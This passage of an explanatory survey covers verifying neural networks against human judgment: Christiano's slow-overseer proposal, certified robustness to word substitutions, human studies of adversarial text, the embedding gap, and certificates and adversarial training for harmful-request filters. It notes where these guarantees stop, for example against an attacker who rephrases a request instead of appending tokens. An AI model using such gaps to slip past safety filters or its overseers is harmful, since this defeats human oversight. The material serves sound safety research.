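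Such a box shows where the classifier changes its answer, which may not be where people change theirs. Suppose a classifier in the two-number example switches from A to B at $v = 0.4$, while people switch at 0.3. The largest box for A then extends to 0.4 and includes points that people call B. A classifier that always answered A would have the largest box possible. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen present their boxes as a way to understand a network's robustness, and the boxes suit that purpose. Someone would have to check a box against human labels before using it as a requirement.

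### A slow judge for a fast model

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted a way to prove that an AI system whose failures could do irreversible damage would never produce an output its overseer would consider catastrophic. The overseer might be a person, or a person working with AI systems, so there is no formula for its judgment. Christiano suggested training a model of the overseer and using it as the specification. Developers would need this model only during verification, not in the finished product, so they could make it more reliable and much slower than the network it checks, then prove that the faster network meets its standard.

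The proposal then uses amplification, which builds a more capable overseer from a weaker process, for example by letting a person consult many copies of a model. If developers have a trustworthy model of the weaker process, they can combine copies of it into a trustworthy model of the stronger overseer. They use this combined model to verify the next fast model, and repeat. The first model in the sequence needs some other justification. Christiano suggested limiting it to a narrow range of questions, making it weak enough to verify more easily, or starting the process from a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules instead of a person.

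One critic objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer takes substantial resources. Someone would also have to generalize from a limited number of the overseer's answers to a specification that covers all possible inputs. Christiano replied that the specification doesn't need to be faster than the model. If it takes somewhat more computation than the model, verification should take only somewhat more computation too.

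The critic then argued that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training, especially in a complex environment. Christiano thought this wasn't true in general. If the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn, verification might add little to the work of training. The critic accepted that the problem doesn't always arise.

Christiano's answer about the computation required is plausible for easy properties, but current verifiers calculate bounds through a judge's layers rather than querying it as they would a person. Exact methods can take exponentially longer as a network grows, so a judge that is slow because it is large could take far more computation to include in a proof than to run. The answer also leaves open how to extend the specification to all inputs. A trained model of the overseer produces an output for every input, but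 on inputs unlike its training data it can make the same errors as any other judge network. Christiano thought that verification would probably give only a partial solution and would need to be combined with other methods.

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024, combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within that model. Some systems have measurable requirements, such as that an aircraft stay on the runway. But if the specification has to rule out "harm" in general and uses a trained network to detect it, a system could be proved to meet the specification and still cause harm that the network classifies as safe. The guarantee also depends on the world model, because consequences that the model omits can't count as violations.

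## Human-judged meaning in text and language models

An attacker can change a picture by too little for people to see, for example by moving a colour value one step out of 255, but a letter in a text is either replaced or left alone. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts can always be told apart. An attacker therefore can't count on people missing a change to a text, and needs one that they consider unimportant.

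Counting edited letters doesn't give a useful distance either. "The brakes are now safe" and "The brakes are not safe" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are the same question in almost entirely different words. An edit limit large enough to allow the second change would also allow almost any other short sentence. Verification of text therefore usually begins with a list of changes, chosen by a person or a program, that are expected to preserve the meaning.

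### Certified word substitution

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word $x_i$ of a text $x$ a set $S(x,i)$, which contains the word itself and its allowed substitutes. If $y$ is the correct label, the property to prove is

$$\text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i) \text{ at every position } i: \quad f(\tilde{x}) = y$$

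If each word in a ten-word sentence has five substitutes, there are six choices at every position and $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, possible sentences. Reviews in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, are much longer, and the median review has $10^{31}$ variants.

Networks that process text first turn each word into a list of numbers, its word vector. At each position, Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. If "good" has the vector (0.8, 0.1), "great" has (0.9, 0.3) and "fine" has (0.5, 0.2), the box covers [0.5, 0.9] for the first number and [0.1, 0.3] for the second. Interval bound propagation passes the boxes for all ten positions through the network together, so the verifier covers 60 million sentences by looking up 60 word vectors.

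The box also contains points such as (0.9, 0.1) that belong to no word, and one such point can make a proof fail. Jia and colleagues therefore added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors so that each box fits its group of substitutes more tightly. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

The table gives their results for one type of network on 1,000 test reviews. The attack searches for a harmful combination of substitutes, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two columns.

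| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the last row, the two figures are nearly equal. Computing the certificates took five seconds, while the attack ran for more than three hours. The tradeoff was a fall in accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

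*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same kind of proof to both character and synonym substitutions. Neither method suits large networks, because interval bounds widen with every layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), these bounds give no usable result for BERT, a widely used language model with about 110 million parameters.

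A program chose the substitutes from up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart, dropping those that made the sentence much less probable according to a language model. Jia and colleagues allowed only one replacement per position, always chosen relative to the original text, because synonyms of synonyms drift in meaning, just as a chain of small changes can turn an image of a cat into one of a dog. When they linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

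### Whether people think the meaning survives

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution rules from an earlier study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which human judges found that the substitutions didn't change the label. They relied on that finding and didn't ask anyone to relabel the altered reviews.

Morris and colleagues checked Alzantot and colleagues' attack and another called TextFooler. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a network and had ten people compare each with its original. The judges rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and Alzantot and colleagues' averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike".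 In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

The wording of the question affects how people judge meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, asked two judges for each task whether the altered sentence was similar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. Judges in the newer study often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common of the five answers.

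Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits on how much each word and the whole sentence could change, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Many of its earlier successes probably came from changing the text's meaning. The drop doesn't show that the networks are robust to every change that preserves meaning, because TextFooler only swaps single words and can't rephrase a sentence.

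In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people which label a text should have, the judgment on which the full property depends. Each person read five reviews altered by an attack and five unaltered ones, and marked each as positive or negative and as written by a person or altered by a computer.

| Attack | Given the original label | Thought to be computer-altered |
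|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers of the BAE and CLARE texts did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing between two labels. A network that changes its label on such a text may therefore not have made a mistake.

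TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones, although people in the same study gave them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Clumsy synonyms can garble what a review says about a film without hiding whether the reviewer liked it. A specification for a sentiment classifier can therefore allow changes that would be unacceptable in a translation. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Verification* that replacing "good" with "best" is harmless for sentiment but can change whether one sentence follows from another.

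The FGA row is the most relevant to the certificates, because FGA is Jia and colleagues' own faster version of the earlier attack. Its 84.2% is not significantly different from the result for unaltered reviews. With about 210 answers per attack, the true figure could be from 79% to 89%, so the attack may have changed the label people would give to a few percent of the texts.

This is fairly good evidence that the substitution lists are safe for moderate changes. But FGA replaced at most 20% of the words, and no text in the study was longer than 50 words. A certificate covers reviews of several hundred words in which every word with a substitute changes at once. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether people kept the label, but their FGA texts all stayed within the 20% limit. People would have to read some heavily altered reviews to check whether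 the certificate requires the right answer for them.

### Boxes around a question

Replacing words from a substitution list can't turn "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?". A chatbot may have to recognise both questions, because some laws and legislative proposals require it to disclose that it isn't human. The R-U-A-Robot dataset, made for this task, contains 6,800 queries, of which 2,720 call for disclosure, 3,400 don't, and 680 are ambiguous. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues count the ambiguous queries as calling for disclosure, as a precaution.

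Researchers use sentence embeddings to cover rewordings of a whole sentence. A large language network $E$ turns the sentence into a single vector, from which a small classifier $N$ determines whether the chatbot must disclose. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. $E$ is far too large to verify, so the verifier examines only $N$ and proves that it gives the same answer throughout some region of vectors.

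Small boxes of equal width around the embeddings of training sentences are a poor choice of region to verify, because very few vectors are the embedding of any sentence, whereas nearly every point near an image is another image. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) argue in *ANTONIO* that boxes small enough to verify will probably contain no new sentences, in which case the proof gives no more assurance than an accuracy test.

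Their tool, also called ANTONIO, instead makes altered copies of each sentence, such as "Are you a robt?" or "Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?". It embeds the original and its copies as vectors and draws the smallest box that contains them. It can first rotate the vectors so that the boxes fit more tightly, and shorten each vector from its original 384 numbers. The table shows the percentage of boxes for which the verifier Marabou proved that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box.

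| Classifier trained | Equal-width boxes, epsilon 0.05 | Boxes around misspellings | Boxes around word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 1.8% | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| Against attacks in equal-width boxes | 18.5% | 22.0% | 41.9% |
| Against attacks in misspelling boxes | 7.4% | 30.4% | 41.9% |
| Against attacks in word-change boxes | 12.2% | 25.8% | 45.1% |

Boxes built from altered sentences were easier to verify in every row, but fewer than half of them were verified even for the best classifier. ERAN, a verifier that computes coarser bounds, never verified more than 10.8% of boxes.

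### The embedding gap

A proof about a box of vectors is useful only if the box contains the right sentences. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with "Are you a robot?" at (0.2, 0.7), "Are you a bot?" at (0.3, 0.6) and "Am I talking to a machine?" at (0.6, 0.9). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.6 for the first number and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the second. Nearly all points in the box correspond to no sentence, but it might contain "Do you like robots?" at (0.5, 0.65). A proof that the chatbot treats every point in the box as asking whether it is a robot would then guarantee that it misunderstands that question.

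Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. They propose reporting three measurements together:

- verifiability, the share of regions for which the proof succeeds;
- generalisability, which measures how well the verified regions capture new sentences with the intended meaning;
- embedding error, which measures how far the verified regions also take in sentences with a different meaning.

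The researchers measure generalisability by having programs generate new variants of the sentences and checking whether their embeddings fall inside the verified regions. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences, so there is a trade-off between verifiability and generalisability. Regions built from altered sentences did better on both than regions of a fixed shape, which the researchers attribute partly to a better choice of size and partly to a better fit. But the test only covers rewordings produced by a program, and callers may use different ones.

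Embedding errors can begin with the rewordings themselves. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues asked Vicuna, a chatbot, to rephrase sentences, including one asking whether the other party was human. Vicuna returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. A box drawn around such a sentence covers the wrong meaning. The researchers therefore check the rewordings with human evaluation and automatic similarity scores. They also leave out some changes for some tasks. For example, they don't add negations to a second dataset, of medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a medical query.

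A person can look at the picture an image generator produces from any latent code, but an embedding can't in general be turned back into a sentence, so nobody can read a counterexample to judge whether it matters. Listing sentences whose embeddings fall inside the box also doesn't show what else the box contains.

The competition's sentence benchmark, safenlp, has the same limitation. Under the rules Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers confirm a counterexample by checking that the vector is within the input limits and running the network on it. A tool can therefore earn full points for a vector that no sentence produces. The scoring is a fair test of verifiers, but the number of boxes a tool decides doesn't measure generalisability or embedding error.

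Other fields that depend on meaning have also left it unspecified. Automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims with already-checked ones. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems, and found that this matching step has no stated criterion for when two claims mean the same thing.

### When the output is what people judge

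A classifier's correct answer depends only on the input, so people can label a test set once and use it for every later model. A language model that writes text has no single correct answer. People have to judge what it wrote, and each new model writes something else. If $M(p)$ is the model's response to a prompt $p$ and $\mathcal{H}$ is the human verdict, the property is

$$\text{for every prompt } p: \quad \mathcal{H}(p, M(p)) = \text{acceptable}$$

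A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 pieces. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the property has to hold for every response such a model might give.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to approach this property for one narrow judgment. A generator proposed continuations of a text, and a classifier had to filter out any that involved an injury. No formula defines an injury in a story, so people had to define the category and label examples. Other people then tried to write texts with injuries that the classifier would miss, some of them using a tool that helped them search for such texts. The researchers retrained the classifier on its failures.

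This training doubled the time an attacker with the tool needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes, and tripled it for attackers without tools. The filter still worked as well on ordinary texts as before. The researchers could also set it to reject anything even slightly doubtful without making the remaining text noticeably worse, much as a classifier may be set to give no answer in doubtful cases.

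These results come from testing rather than proof, and they show that failures remained. One person working an eight-hour day would still find about 18, at 26 minutes per failure.

Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on language models has moved to problems that are less clearly defined than norm-ball robustness, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warn that progress was slow even on the simpler norm-ball problem. A short program can check whether a norm-ball attack stayed within epsilon and changed the label, but two researchers may disagree about whether an attack meant to elicit a harmful response worked, and then they can't compare their defences.

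The argument is convincing for verdicts such as "harmful", but it doesn't apply equally to everything a language model does. For example, another program can check exactly whether a model has printed a certain password or called a program that deletes files. The clarity of the norm-ball problem also had a drawback, since it came from leaving out the human judge.

### What certificates for language models cover

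Some certificates apply to language models used as classifiers. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues list seven statistical methods from 2020 to 2023 that certify labels, such as a review's sentiment, against changes to the text's words. Most of them run the network on between 5,000 and about 30,000 randomly altered copies of each text, as randomised smoothing does for brightness. The largest network listed has on the order of a billion parameters, far too many for interval bounds. These certificates also assume that the altered text keeps its label, so the human studies of word substitution apply to them too.

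For models that write text, the certificates of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover either a bounded number of edits to a prompt or a declared distribution of prompts. For example, a bounded-edit certificate can cover a filter for harmful requests when an attacker may add up to 20 word pieces to the end of a request. The filter checks the full prompt, then checks it with the last piece removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if any of these 21 versions is classified as harmful. One version is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful on its own, it will still block it after the attacker's additions.

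The proof needs no bounds on the network's calculations, so it works for filters of any size. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request. Repeated checking also causes false alarms. If the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless texts and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts.

The second kind of certificate is an estimate with a guaranteed margin. An evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts, for example by combining a list of requests with a list of disguises, then draws 1,000 at random and has the responses judged. If none is unacceptable, then by the rule used earlier for generators, the true rate of unacceptable responses under that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. As before, the bound doesn't hold for prompts that an attacker chooses.

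People can't practically read thousands of responses, so another model usually judges them. The certificate then bounds how often that model flags a response, which may differ from how often people would. Researchers commonly report how often the judge agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading. If people consider 2% of responses harmful, a judge that calls every response harmless agrees with them 98% of the time but misses all the harmful ones.

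A more useful check is to have people read a random sample of the responses that the judge accepted. But to support a limit of 0.3%, they would have to read about 1,000 responses and object to none, which is as many as the certificate itself needed. An automated judge saves human work only if we assume that its error rate in an earlier test still holds for the new responses.

Results from simpler automated judges cast doubt on that assumption. TextFooler accepts a substitution only if a sentence-comparison network rates the new text as similar enough to the old. The network's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.78 on a standard benchmark. Yet when Morris and colleagues asked people about texts that passed this check, the average answer was close to "not sure". The benchmark contained ordinary pairs of sentences, while the attack searched for texts that would fool a classifier and still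 pass the check. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a grammar checker. It reported errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people who compared the texts with the originals saw new errors in 40.6%.
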